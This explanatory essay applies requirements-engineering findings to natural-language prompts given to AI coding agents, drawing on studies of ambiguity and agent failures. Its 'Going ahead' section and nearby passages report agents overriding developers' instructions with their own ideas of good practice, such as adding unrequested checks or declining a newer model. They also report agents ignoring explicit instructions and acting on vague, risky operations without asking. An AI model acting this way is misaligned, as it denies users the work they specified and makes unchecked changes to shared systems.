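# What requirements engineering teaches about specifying work to AI in natural language

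## What do requirements engineers study, and why compare a prompt to a requirement?

Requirements engineering is the part of software engineering that deals with finding out what a system should do and writing it down so that other people can build it. A requirement is a condition the result must meet to be acceptable to the people who asked for it, and a specification is the written description that goes to the builders. For most of the field's history, the builders were programmers. Today many requests go straight to a coding agent, an AI system that reads files, runs commands and changes code over many steps. The request, called a prompt, is written in natural language and is sometimes a single sentence.

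Requirements engineering researchers have spent decades studying what goes wrong when one party describes software in ordinary prose and another builds it. It is unclear whether their findings still hold when the builder is an AI system, and the answer may differ for each finding.

### One small project

In an invented example, a veterinary clinic loses money because clients forget their appointments, so its manager hires a small software firm to build a program that texts them reminders. Someone at the firm, who may be a requirements engineer, a business analyst or a programmer, has to learn what the clinic needs. Practitioners call this work elicitation, and it takes more than asking the manager, who talks about missed appointments and lost fees. That person also spends a morning sitting beside the receptionist, who mentions that a family with four dogs complained the last time it got four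 letters on the same day.

Next the engineer compares the answers, a step called analysis. The manager wants clients to cancel by phone only, so that the receptionist can offer them another date. The receptionist wants them to cancel by text, because the phone rings constantly. If nobody resolves this conflict now, a programmer will resolve it later, alone, by writing one version or the other.

Specification means writing down what the program must do, in sentences such as "The program sends each household at most one message a day." For validation, the engineer takes the text back to the clinic, perhaps with a mock-up of the message, and asks whether a program that did exactly this would solve the problem. Verification checks the finished program against the specification, and a program can pass it and still be of no use to the clinic. Requirements also change. When the clinic opens a second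 branch in spring, every reminder needs an address, and someone has to trace which sentences of the specification the new branch affects.

Real projects mix these activities. In *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents*, Ge, Feng and colleagues (2026) write that the stages of software development can overlap and repeat as understanding improves. They surveyed 355 papers on how developers build AI agents and found the most research on testing and the least on requirements.

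Practitioners call anyone with an interest in the outcome a stakeholder. Here the stakeholders include the manager who pays, the receptionist who uses the program, the programmers who maintain it, the dog owners who get the messages, and whoever enforces the data protection law that covers the owners' phone numbers. The field exists because the people who need something built are usually not the people who can build it, and because clients often know less about their own needs than they think.

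Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, gave the classic account of why requirements are hard in *No Silver Bullet* (1986). He argued that the hardest part of software work is "deciding precisely what to build", and that mistakes there do the most damage to the finished system and are the hardest to fix later. He wrote that clients do not know what they want and usually do not know which questions they would have to answer. He thought it impossible for them, even working with engineers, to specify a modern software product completely and correctly before trying some versions of it. He therefore recommended building prototypes early and showing them to people.

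Brooks supported the claim with arithmetic. He divided the difficulty of software into essence, which is working out an intricate set of interlocking concepts, and accident, which is expressing those concepts in a programming language and getting them onto a machine. Better tools remove only accident. If accident takes half of all effort, eliminating it can at most double output. A tenfold gain would require accident to take nine tenths of the effort, which Brooks doubted. He gave no measurements of how effort divides between the two. He argued from long experience and described his central premise as a belief.

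He also looked at "automatic programming", which meant generating a program from a statement of the problem. It worked in a few areas, such as sorting, where a handful of parameters describe the whole problem, but he found it hard to imagine how the technique could spread to ordinary software. It has since done so. His claim about the hardest part may still hold, though, because a machine that can write any program one describes still needs the description.

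### How a requirement goes wrong

The clinic can supply an example of each basic defect:

- *Ambiguous*: "The program sends a reminder two days before the appointment." For a Monday appointment one programmer picks Saturday, and another, who counts working days, picks Thursday.
- *Missing*: no sentence tells the program to stop sending reminders for an animal that has died.
- *Wrong*: the specification sets a fee for cancelling with less than 12 hours' notice, and the clinic's rule is 24.
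- *Conflicting*: one sentence sends a reminder to every owner, and another forbids messages to owners who have not agreed to them.
- *Changed*: the clinic moved after the engineer wrote the specification, and the reminders still give the old address.

In everyday talk, people call nearly all of these problems "ambiguous", but they differ in how they can be found. "Two days" is ambiguous because it has two reasonable readings that lead to different programs. The clinic's text is under-specified because it never mentions dead animals, and a careful reader who didn't know the clinic could go over it ten times without noticing a problem. "12 hours" is a plain error because its meaning is clear but is not what the clinic wants. Close reading can therefore catch an ambiguity, but catching a missing or wrong requirement takes knowledge of the clinic.

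Vague wording is close to the border between ambiguity and omission. "Remind clients in good time" states a condition, unlike the silence about dead animals, but leaves the reader to decide how early the reminder should be. It counts as ambiguity because reasonable readers will choose different times.

### From autocomplete to agents

Programmers first met generative AI at work as autocomplete. Tools such as GitHub Copilot, which appeared in 2021, suggested the next line or few lines while a programmer typed, and the programmer took the suggestion or typed on. Chat came next. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an account from June 2026 by the company that makes the Claude models, people used chatbots between 2023 and 2025 to produce short snippets, which they copied into their editors. From 2025 coding agents wrote and edited code on their own, sometimes whole files. Agents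 now run the code too, and hand hours of work to other agents. In March 2024 Claude Opus 3 could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes; two years later Claude Opus 4.6 managed tasks of 12 hours. (Such figures mark the length at which a model succeeds about half the time.)

The big change for the person asking is how much they delegate, meaning how many unstated details they leave to someone or something else. Accepting a line of code they have just read delegates very little. A request for work that would take a person 12 hours leaves many small decisions to the agent, and the person asking may never hear about most of them.

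Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, coined the slogans for this way of working. Soon after ChatGPT came out in 2022, he posted that English was "the hot new programming language" (*Communications of the ACM*). He named "vibe coding" in a post of 2 February 2025 (O'Toole 2025, *Word*, American Dialect Society mailing list). He described accepting every change unread, pasting error messages back in without comment, and letting the code grow beyond his understanding, which he thought "not too bad for throwaway weekend projects".

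People soon used "vibe coding" for other kinds of work too. Fowler (2026), in *Vibe Coding*, would reserve the term for cases where nobody looks at the code, and uses "agentic programming" for cases where AI writes all the code but people still review it. A vibe coder can judge the program only by trying it, and so won't notice what the prompt left out until the program does something unexpected.

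Estimates of how much code AI writes depend on who measures it. Anthropic, which sells Claude, said that as of May 2026 Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged, up from low single digits before February 2025. By September, Claude's share of contributions had passed 90%, according to the company's filing for a stock market listing, which Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* covered. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that the filing doesn't define "contribution". Anthropic also concedes in the filing that no third party has verified several of its internal metrics.

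Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that 75% of the company's new code was AI-generated in April 2026, up from 50% the previous autumn and 25% in 2024, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026). The Russian technology company Yandex claimed a figure of 90% of new lines for November 2026, in a statement published in Sostav's *96% инженеров «Яндекса» используют ИИ при написании кода*.

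These companies build AI themselves, so they are poor guides to everyone else. Nobody has measured the share of code that AI generates across the whole industry, as EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) noted. The closest figure comes from a Sonar survey, whose respondents estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code they committed in 2025. That measure is looser than Google's and relies on self-reports.

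### A prompt as a requirement

If people now program by describing what they want, their descriptions may have the same problems that requirements engineers have long dealt with. Vogelsang (2024) made this comparison early, in *From Specifications to Prompts*, calling prompts "expressions of requirements" because they convey a user's needs and expectations to a language model. Most prompting advice of the time, such as beginning with an action word or adding context, seemed to him to come from trial and error, while requirements engineers had a long tradition of methods for describing needs precisely. He listed four goals of requirements engineering: to know all the relevant requirements, to get the stakeholders to agree on them, to document them suitably and to manage them systematically. These goals raise corresponding questions about a prompt: whether it contains everything relevant, whether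 all the people it affects agree with it, whether anyone needs to keep it, and which version of it, given to which model, produced a particular piece of code.

His column describes a prompt that asked ChatGPT for a dice game. Each of two players starts with 10 points, adds even throws, subtracts odd ones, and loses when the points are "too low". ChatGPT returned code that ended the game at 0 points or fewer, without asking about the vague phrase or mentioning it. With that limit, nobody can lose before their second throw, since getting from 10 to 0 takes two fives. If the person had meant 5, a single five would have been enough to lose.

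The same prompt also leaves out a stopping rule. Even throws of a six-sided die average 4 and odd throws average 3, so scores rise by half a point per throw on average, and some games will never end unless the programmer or the model makes up a rule for stopping them. "Too low" is an ambiguity and the missing stopping rule is under-specification, and neither would produce an error message.

One example cannot show that vague wording makes projects fail, and 0 is a sensible limit that may have been exactly what the person meant. Vogelsang's claims are modest too. He took his warning signs from requirements smells, which are features of wording that signal a possible defect. He wrote that such signs "may predict" a loss of quality, and he called the experiments initial. He also left open whether a prompt is a requirement, a passing draft, or very high-level code. The idea of a prompt as code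 is old. Brooks quotes the computer scientist David Parnas, who said that automatic programming had always been a euphemism for programming in a higher-level language than was then available. Whether a prompt is code matters in practice because a programming language forces its user to be exact and English does not.

A prompt differs from a requirements specification in what it contains and who reads it. It can include background, input data and instructions such as "look at the log files first", which tells the AI how to work rather than setting a condition on the result. A specification usually has several readers over months or years, while a prompt may have only the AI, which starts work at once, unless the team practises spec-driven development and has people review a written specification before the agent writes code.

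There is also evidence that current models handle vague requests well. Anthropic reports that Claude can work out how to solve an underspecified problem, and that its success rate on the most open-ended coding sessions reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude graded the sessions, counting one as a success if the agent clearly did the task without needing corrections. A failure that appeared later, such as a reminder sent three weeks afterwards about a dead dog, would not lower that rate. Anthropic acknowledges that large gaps remain in Claude's judgement about which goals to choose, which is close to what Brooks considered the hard part.

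Meanwhile, the work of telling AI what to do has grown. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that among Anthropic's staff, setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026, and that agents spent around 80% of session time waiting for human input. IT之家's *全球近 3 万开发者洞察* reports on a 2026 survey of 28,945 developers by the toolmaker JetBrains, in which 38% had trouble getting AI tools to produce the result they expected and 42% spent more time correcting or rewriting the output. These numbers fit the idea that describing the task has become the bottleneck, but they do not establish it, because an agent may be waiting only for someone to approve a command, and a tool can get a clear request wrong.

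### What "predicts" means

A finding of requirements engineering predicts failure if the defect it identifies is associated with a higher failure rate when AI does the work, other causes held constant. A result fails if it misses a requirement, whether or not the prompt stated it. A dice game that runs smoothly but stops at the wrong score has failed, and so has a program that crashes. A defect that raised failures from 30 in 100 to 45 in 100 would predict failure, even though most requests with that defect would still succeed.

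It is hard to isolate the effect of a vague request, because people tend to write vague requests for big, murky tasks, and agents do worse on such tasks anyway. Suppose agents fail on 60 of 100 vague requests and on 30 of 100 clear ones. If the vague requests came mostly with the larger tasks, task size might explain the whole gap. A cleaner test is to take one task with a clear request, make a phrase vague or delete a requirement, and run both versions many times on the same model with the same final checks. But a researcher may delete something that no real person would leave out, or that any model would guess. Comparing real requests for tasks of similar size avoids artificial edits but leaves more room for hidden causes.

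A finding may hold for human builders but not for AI, or the reverse. Having a hundred teams build the same clinic program from slightly different specifications would be impractical, but running one prompt a hundred times is easy, so a claim that was always shaky for people may get its first decent test with AI. A solid finding may also stop holding as models improve. Vogelsang's trial dates from 2024, when four-minute tasks were about the limit for Claude Opus 3. Most of the evidence comes from software, where automated tests can often check a result. Requests for a legal memo or a travel plan rarely come with such a check, so we can be less confident that the findings apply to them.

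Programmers also repaired many bad requirements without anyone noticing, by using common sense or asking, so the harm a defect caused when people did the work can understate how bad the text was.

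## How does an AI agent read a request differently from a programmer?

A programmer who built the reminder program for the veterinary clinic might have phoned to ask about animals that had died, or left them out without telling anyone. An AI agent given the same text has no history with the clinic and may not stop to ask. It can search all of the clinic's existing code, it may write different programs from the same request, and its work costs little. Often the person who wrote the request is also the only one who checks the result. Any of these differences could make a finding of requirements engineering matter more, less or not at all.

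### Common sense

Bertrand Meyer, who designed the programming language Eiffel and has long worked on proving programs correct, argues in *AI for software engineering* (2025) that vague requirements will do more harm once AI writes the code. He points out that "just" stating what one needs, as people are promised they can do with AI, is requirements engineering. He considers it one of the hardest parts of software work and compares it to programming without the algorithms. Companies have managed by writing down only enough for developers to start and tolerating slightly wrong requirements, because they expect programmers to apply common sense. Even correct requirements go stale when the code changes and nobody updates the text. If a company generates code directly from that text, "good-enough requirements may no longer be good enough", because the code will do what the text says, even where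 the text is wrong.

Someone has to check that the generated code does what the client wanted, and that requires an exact statement of what the client wanted. Meyer's remedy is to write that statement in a formal language, precisely enough that software can prove whether the program satisfies it. He wants AI to help draft it, but admits that such a specification is as hard to write as the program.

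The argument depends on generated code doing what the text says, and Meyer adds the proviso "if correctly generated". That describes a compiler, which translates literally, better than it describes a language model. If the specification doesn't mention dead animals, code from a literal translator will go on sending reminders for them. A language model has been trained on many descriptions of clinics, customers and booking systems, and may well add the check unasked. ChatGPT did something similar when it interpreted "too low" in the dice game as 0. A language model may therefore supply the common sense that a programmer would, in which case it matters which gaps it can fill.

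Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, tested this on routine operations work, such as deleting old branches of code or rolling back a release. They wrote 32 versions of the instruction for each of 69 tasks. The versions differed in how clearly they stated the action, how exactly they named the object and how much damage a mistake could do, while the simulated environment and the right answer stayed the same. A run counted as safe if the agent did the intended thing and nothing more. When the instruction named the object exactly, 67.9% of the runs in which the agent acted were safe. When it used a phrase that fitted several objects, such as "the old one", 8.6% were. Vagueness about the action lowered the rate less, from 50.9% to 29.4%. Most of these agents ran on small models such as Claude Haiku 4.5, and larger ones may guess better.

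An AI agent's general knowledge seems to help when most people would want the same thing. It doesn't help with facts specific to the client's workplace, such as which of three old branches a colleague still needs, though a programmer who had worked there for a year might know them.

An agent that usually guesses unstated details correctly can still be likely to get at least one wrong. Meyer repeats the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's calculation that if each module of a program has a 99.9% chance of being correct, and errors are independent, a program of a thousand modules has about a 37% chance of being correct throughout. The same calculation applies to unstated details. If a request leaves 50 decisions open, and the agent settles each one as the client would have wanted 98% of the time, it gets all 50 right in about 36% of cases. A programmer who guessed equally well would face the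 same odds, but could ask the client about the five most doubtful decisions.

### Does better AI need better specifications?

In *The Specification Paradox*, Sirqueira and Faciroli (2026) go further than Meyer. They argue that the more capable AI becomes at writing software, the more the result depends on people specifying it correctly and completely. A human developer may notice that two requirements contradict each other and ask about them, whereas an AI system may build something plausible from the flawed requirements. They write that AI "transforms ambiguity into executable behavior". Their position paper relies on other people's studies and contains no new data.

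Programmers, too, have always turned ambiguous requirements into definite behaviour, as when one decided that "two days before" a Monday appointment meant Saturday. The paper warns more specifically that one reading of an unclear requirement can now spread quickly through the code, the tests and the documentation. If the same agent writes all three, the tests will pass and the documentation will match even if the reading is wrong. A human tester who read the requirement separately might have interpreted it differently.

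Testing the paradox that better models need context more requires data on models of different strength. Sirqueira and Faciroli cite one such experiment, in which Hassani and colleagues had models analyse legal requirements either sentence by sentence or with the surrounding paragraph. Adding the paragraph raised GPT-4's accuracy from about 41% to 81%, GPT-3.5's from 30% to 63% and Mixtral's from 33% to 69%. GPT-4 gained the most points, but all three models roughly doubled their scores, so the experiment hardly shows that better models need context more. It also tested how well models read rules rather than how well they build software.

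Records of real work are a better test. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected public logs of 20,574 coding-agent sessions from 1,639 software projects. They used a language model to identify 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. Between February 2025 and April 2026, these episodes became less frequent per message, but the share in which the agent had misread the developer's intention showed no significant trend, either in code editors or at the command line. If weak requests caused more trouble with better agents, one would expect at least that share to rise.

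This does not refute the paradox, because models, tools and the mix of projects all changed over those months, and chat logs don't show missing requirements that nobody noticed. A more modest version of the paradox follows from Brooks's arithmetic. If writing code takes less and less effort, deciding what to build makes up a larger share of the remaining effort. That can be true even if agents get better at coping with poor descriptions.

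### Going ahead

A contractor can turn down a request that seems dangerous or senseless, but the agents that Ji and colleagues tested refused in at most 2.5% of runs for any combination of model and tool. They went ahead about as often when a mistake would affect a shared or live system (64.0% of runs) as when it would stay contained (65.5%).

How often agents asked questions varied much more. An agent built on the model DeepSeek-v4 asked in 1.7% of runs, while Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in 44.5% in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. The same small OpenAI model asked in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's own tool and in 10.5% in a different one. So some agents, but not all, hardly ever ask. Whether their questions prevent failures is a separate matter. Ji and colleagues did not give the instructions to human engineers, so we can't tell from the experiment how many people would also have guessed.

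Requirements engineers worry mostly about sentences that a reader may misunderstand, but AI agents also disregard clear ones. Tang and colleagues found that the agent had broken an explicit instruction in 38.33% of the episodes they studied and had misread the developer's intention in 26.95%, though an episode could count as both. Misreadings often began with a gap in the request. For example, one developer asked for pagination, meaning pages to click through, and the agent built a list that scrolled forever. But a gap or ambiguity in the request was a cause in only 15.36% of all episodes, while failure to follow an instruction was a cause in 36.49%. Better wording might prevent some of those failures, even though the request was not at fault. These figures are rough because a language model assigned the causes. It agreed with human experts 72% of the time and could not determine a cause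 in more than a quarter of the episodes.

An agent's general knowledge can lead it to override a request. In a small number of episodes, agents followed their own idea of good practice over the developer's instructions, adding checks for unusual input to scripts that were supposed to stay minimal or declining to use a model newer than their training data. A programmer may have the same reflexes, but will usually remember a correction in the next project after hearing it once.

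### The same request twice

*The Illusion of Safety* (2026) notes that one prompt can produce structurally different programs on separate runs. It credits Ouyang and colleagues with the first systematic study of the effect, in which ChatGPT's answers to repeated requests varied in correctness as well as style. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus recorded 60,000 attempts by agents at SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real problems from open-source projects, and ran every set-up ten times. Success rates differed between runs even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove chance from the model's choice of words. The gap between single runs was 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, according to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026). That guide also cites research in which changing a prompt's format without changing its meaning moved accuracy by a median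 of 7.5 points, whereas few programmers would build a worse system because a client had switched from bullet points to paragraphs.

Human builders also differ from one another. Simula, a Norwegian research laboratory, sent 81 companies one specification for a web-based system to keep track of its studies. It received 35 bids and had four of the companies build the system independently. In *Variability and Reproducibility in Software Engineering*, Anda, Sjøberg and Mockus (2009) divided the mean of each measure by its standard deviation, so a high value means similar results. The four systems were similarly easy to use, but they differed a lot in reliability and ease of maintenance, and the bid prices varied widely. These results show that one specification did not guarantee one outcome, though they don't show how often two companies read the same sentence differently.

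Differences between programs are often harmless. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) points out that two implementations can satisfy the same requirement and behave the same way in every respect that matters. The clinic won't care how the program stores phone numbers, but it will care if one run produces a program that sends Monday's reminders on Saturday and another produces one that sends them on Thursday. Someone who ran the prompt five times and compared the programs could discover that "two days" was ambiguous.

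Agreement among all five programs proves less. Anda and colleagues cite an experiment in which 27 students each wrote their own version of a small program. Several programs failed on the same inputs much more often than independent errors would explain, and in several cases the students had made the same logical mistake. Five runs of one model have far more in common than 27 students, so they may well misread the request in the same way.

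### From requirement to prompt

For *From Requirements to Code*, Ullrich, Koch and Vogelsang (2025) interviewed 18 practitioners at 14 companies about what they do with a requirement when they want AI to write the code. The interviews took place between November 2024 and February 2025. The participants, recruited through the researchers' own network, were eight developers, five team leads and five people in other technical or product roles. Several had given a model a requirement as their company had written it, and had thrown the code away. One had asked for a command interface for a particular multimeter, straight from his catalogue of requirements, and never got anything ready to use.

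Instead, the interviewees first broke a requirement down into programming tasks small enough that they could say which logic to use or which function to call. Then they added constraints. Ten mentioned the programming language and libraries, five mentioned unit tests (small automated checks of single pieces of code), and others named data formats or the company's infrastructure. Three said programmers had always broken requirements down like this, and one of them said it happened subconsciously. If so, some of the common sense in Meyer's argument was this unwritten step, and developers who use AI now have to write part of it out.

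The interviews also show how a shared history helps colleagues understand a request. At one company, "cloud-native" is shorthand for where an application should run, which basic systems it should use and how its parts should fit together. A colleague understands all this from the word, but a model has only the general meaning to work from. Yet one developer said that if he had to think of every little thing and write it into the prompt, he would no longer need the AI.

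The eighteen participants were a small and possibly unusual group from the researchers' own network, and they used chat windows and autocomplete. Some of their extra work arose only because the model could not see the code. One team lead complained that it lacked information about which functions the company already had, but an agent can find them by searching the repository. An agent might even catch a wrong requirement. If the clinic's billing program already charges for cancellations with less than 24 hours' notice, an agent that reads it has reason to doubt the "12 hours" in the specification, while a new contractor given only the document would not. But agents do not always read enough. In 11.11% of the episodes that Tang and colleagues studied, one cause of the trouble was that the agent acted before gathering enough information about the project. The repository also won't contain the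 receptionist's story about the family with four dogs unless somebody wrote it down.

Requirements documents often separate what a system should do from how to build it, but prompts mostly mix the two. *Prompts Blend Requirements and Solutions* (Chakraborty and Steghöfer, 2026) describes a "Prompt Triangle" of three ingredients: functionality and quality (the requirement), general solutions such as a choice of technology, and specific solutions such as an exact function signature. The researchers randomly sampled 359 opening prompts from ChatGPT conversations that developers had shared in 2023, had Claude classify them, and reviewed the results. Of the 290 prompts about coding, 247 (85.2%) contained all three ingredients, and only two contained just a requirement.

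The bar for a "solution" is low, since the words "in Python" count as one in the paper's examples. The prompts are also three years old, and the paper, a self-described vision paper, does not test whether mixed prompts lead to better or worse code. Still, the count shows that people who write prompts seldom leave the "how" entirely to the AI.

A reader has to tell a condition from a suggestion. In another example, a developer writes that he thinks the best place for update notices is in the title bars of Mac windows, then asks for a plan to put them there. The classification lists the place as a specific solution. A colleague who knew a better one would probably mention it, but an agent has to decide whether "I think" leaves room for that. *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* (2026) includes an interview with a practitioner whose team writes "must" instead of "should" in its instructions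 because the agent may treat "should" as optional.

### Cheap code and a lone reviewer

Brooks's advice to build prototypes early is now easy to follow. Chakraborty and Steghöfer expect developers to keep the functionality constant and generate prototypes of different designs in seconds instead of days. This speed may be the best reason to think some of the old findings will matter less, because preventing a misunderstanding is less useful when it takes ten minutes to fix.

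Meyer doubts that cheap code changes much for professional software. He estimates, without giving a source, that coding is 10 to 20% of the cost of a typical project, so even free code would save at most a fifth. He makes an exception for what he calls casual software, such as a program for planning a dance club, where people tolerate errors and coding is most of the work. Prototypes also reveal only what somebody notices while trying them. The manager of the clinic could try ten versions of the reminder program in an afternoon, but she would not discover the missing rule unless the test data included a dead animal.

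The manager might also have nobody else checking her request. In the original project she paid for, an engineer asked the questions and a programmer then read the answers. At one of the companies in the interview study, a product owner writes a short description of what users need and the developers turn it into a technical specification, so at least two people have thought about the text before any code exists. With an agent, the manager can do all of this herself. She will ask for cancellation by phone only, clearly and completely as far as she knows. The agent will have no reason to object, and nobody will have sat beside the receptionist to see how cancellations are handled. Neither a closer reading of the prompt nor a better model would help, so the findings about elicitation probably matter more for people who work this way.

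When the person who wrote the request is also the reviewer, she may forget to check for the same things she forgot to ask for. Yet the checking depends heavily on her. Of the episodes that Tang and colleagues found, only 9.33% were visibly resolved within the conversation. In 91.49% of those, the agent fixed the problem only after the developer objected, and in 2.99% it corrected itself unprompted. *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* warns that it is hard to tell later which assumptions in the code came from the developer and which from the agent. The prompts could help, but none of the 18 people Ullrich and colleagues interviewed kept theirs as documentation.

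## Does ambiguous wording predict failure?

When de Bruijn and Dekkers wrote *Ambiguity in Natural Language Software Requirements* (2010), there was little evidence for the common claim that ambiguous requirements make software projects fail. Since then, researchers have looked for ambiguous sentences in real projects and added ambiguity to prompts to see whether AI writes worse code. In most of these studies, ambiguity did less harm than the claim suggests.

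### Kinds of ambiguity

In 2003 Berry, Kamsties and Krieger published a handbook for requirements writers that sorts ambiguities by their source. Some invented sentences about the clinic's reminder program illustrate the main types:

- *Lexical*: a word has more than one meaning. In "The message includes the client's number", the number could be a phone number or the number on the client's file. Berry (2007), in *Ambiguity in Natural Language Requirements Documents*, distinguishes unrelated words that look the same, such as the two kinds of "bank", from words with several related meanings, such as "green".
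- *Syntactic*: the grammar allows more than one structure. "Remind owners of dogs and cats over ten years old" may or may not include the owner of a two-year-old dog.
- *Semantic*: the words and the grammar are clear, but the sentence still has two meanings. "Every client gets a link for changing the appointment" could mean one link for everybody or one each.
- *Pragmatic*: the meaning depends on the situation. "Send tomorrow's reminders at the end of the day" may mean six o'clock to the receptionist and midnight to a programmer.
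- *Vague*: the expression has no clear boundary, like "in good time".

Other researchers define these categories differently. Vogelsang, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of Requirements Smells in Prompts*, class "at the end of each day" as semantic. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, call a requirement vague if it omits a necessary detail, which is close to under-specification. Tjong, Hartley and Berry accept that ambiguity and imprecision are different, but treat them as one because the same writing rules help with both. So if one study finds that semantic ambiguity does the most harm, other researchers may use that term for something else.

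Grammar alone makes most sentences ambiguous, but hardly anyone notices because the context leaves only one sensible reading. In 2006 Chantree and colleagues therefore used the word "nocuous" for ambiguities that different readers resolve differently. De Bruijn and Dekkers compared grammatical ambiguity with actual disagreement in 102 requirements from a Dutch software project. A parser, a program that works out the grammatical structure of sentences, found more than one structure for 94 of the 95 requirements it could process, with an average of 33, although it stopped counting at 50. Yet three experienced professionals agreed on the meaning of 36 of the 102.

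Readers who agree on what a requirement means may still have missed an ambiguity in it. All three professionals interpreted "overview of old and new values with difference percentages" the same way, but the phrase does not specify whether to divide the difference by the old value or the new one. A rise from 40 to 50 is 25% of the old value and 20% of the new one. Kamsties, Berry and Paech (2001) had warned that clients and developers can disagree about a requirement without being aware of it. Tjong and colleagues attribute this to readers who subconsciously settle on one meaning and think they have understood the text, which leaves them no reason to ask a question.

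### Two studies of human projects

The Dutch project was a data-processing system that took about 21 person-years to build. It was cancelled in May 2009, after independent testers found more than 100 blocking problems. The contractor blamed the requirements, which were indeed unclear. The three professionals, who had not worked on the project, spent two and a half days writing down what they took each requirement to mean. They came up with two readings for 41 of the 102 requirements and three for another 25.

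De Bruijn and Dekkers then looked for the causes of 40 of the most serious problems, choosing five because ambiguity seemed a likely cause and the other 35 at random. They counted ambiguity as the cause only if the program satisfied one valid reading, the testers had rejected it because of another, and clearer wording would have prevented the dispute. They also excluded cases where the testers had understood the requirement as the contractor did but preferred a different design. Only one problem met all the conditions. The requirement said that batch programs should finish "within a reasonable time frame", and an engineer spent roughly 550 hours making them faster, on a project that overran by 30,000 hours.

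The contractor probably deserves much of the credit, since it knew from the start that the text was unclear. Its team budgeted 180 hours for workshops with the client, held them, and wrote an elaborate design. De Bruijn and Dekkers speculate that a document that looks good could be more dangerous, because developers would be less inclined to question it. That possibility matters for AI because people rarely hold workshops to clarify a prompt, and some agents hardly ever ask questions.

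Some of the vagueness was also deliberate. The requirements said that users should be able to control the application by keyboard as well as by mouse, and left the choice of keys to the contractor. The testers hadn't discovered the controls the contractor had built, so they reported that the keyboard did not work. A client who doesn't care which keys the program uses loses nothing by leaving them open. Gervasi and Zowghi (2010), in *On the Role of Ambiguity in RE*, similarly object to treating ambiguity merely as a defect to avoid at all costs.

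A larger study reached much the same result. In *Requirement Ambiguity Not as Important as Expected*, Philippo, Heijstek and colleagues (2013) collected data on 40 industrial projects and found no correlation between how ambiguous a project's requirements were and how successful it was. Their analysis of causes showed that ambiguity did not lead to more defects in testing either. They then interviewed experts and listed nine factors that raise or lower the risk from ambiguous requirements.

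With only 40 projects, a correlation has to reach about 0.3 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a weak relationship. Teams may also have compensated for unclear documents by talking more to their clients, as the Dutch contractor did. Neither study shows how an ambiguous sentence affects the work when the builder has no other information. Researchers can test that by giving an AI model the sentence without letting it ask questions.

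### Two readings of "remove duplicates"

Yang and colleagues give a formal test for whether an ambiguity matters in code. A requirement is ambiguous for code generation if it has two plausible readings that produce different outputs for at least one input.

In one of their examples, the task is to write a function that removes "duplicate occurrences" from a list of whole numbers and keeps the rest in their original order. Given [1,2,2,3,4,4,5], one programmer may remove every number that occurs more than once, which gives [1,3,5]. Another may keep the first copy of each number, which gives [1,2,3,4,5]. The outputs differ, so the requirement is ambiguous. Both readings give the same output for a list without repeats, such as [1,2,3], so testing only such lists would not reveal the problem.

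The test depends heavily on what counts as "plausible". Another example is "Sort the list and return the unique elements in it", where "it" could mean the sorted list or the original one. But someone who asks for a sorted list presumably wants the answer sorted. The paper's second program sorts the list, ignores the result and returns the unique elements of the original in no particular order. The ambiguity does almost no harm in practice, since even that program would probably give the right answer here, because the standard version of Python happens to list small whole numbers in a set from lowest to highest.

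Yang and colleagues built a benchmark called Orchid from 1,304 programming tasks, each of which involves writing a single function. They took 164 tasks from HumanEval+, a collection of short exercises, and 1,140 from BigCodeBench, whose tasks are harder. The model DeepSeek-V3 rewrote each requirement four times, once each with a lexical ambiguity, a syntactic ambiguity, a semantic ambiguity and a vague expression. People then spent over 246 hours checking the rewrites of 328 tasks to make sure that the original meaning was still plausible and that a second reading would lead to a different program. Nobody checked the rewrites of the other 976 tasks individually.

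Six models wrote five programs for each version of each requirement. The tests stayed the same, so a program passed only if it followed the original meaning. The table shows the results for the HumanEval+ tasks. The "Original" column gives the percentage of programs that passed all the tests when the requirement was clear, and the other columns show the change in percentage points after the rewrites.

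| Model | Original | Lexical | Syntactic | Semantic | Vague |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama | 33.7 | −4.4 | −2.9 | −2.3 | −7.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder | 69.2 | −6.6 | −3.8 | −2.9 | −9.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 81.2 | −4.0 | −2.3 | −7.1 | −11.5 |
| Claude 3.5 | 76.7 | −8.7 | −31.1 | −2.4 | −8.8 |
| GPT-4 | 72.7 | −8.8 | −3.7 | −6.3 | −12.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77.7 | −1.1 | −1.6 | −4.0 | −4.4 |

Every rewrite lowered every model's score, and vague requirements lowered it most for five of the six models. On the BigCodeBench tasks, though, semantic ambiguity did the most harm, with a median loss of about 7 points, compared with about 3 for vagueness. Syntactic ambiguity made little difference on those tasks except to GPT-4. Claude 3.5 lost 31 points to syntactic ambiguity on the HumanEval+ tasks but less than 2 on the others, so the 31-point loss is hard to interpret.

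Yang and colleagues report an average loss of 7.2 points across all tasks and models, and conclude that highly advanced models lost the most. Much of this comes from GPT-4, whose score on the BigCodeBench tasks fell by 27 to 32 points for all four types of ambiguity, including the syntactic kind that hardly affected the other models. Four different kinds of rewriting are unlikely to lower a score by almost the same amount, so something else may have gone wrong with GPT-4 on those tasks. Without GPT-4's BigCodeBench results, the average loss is about 4.4 points.

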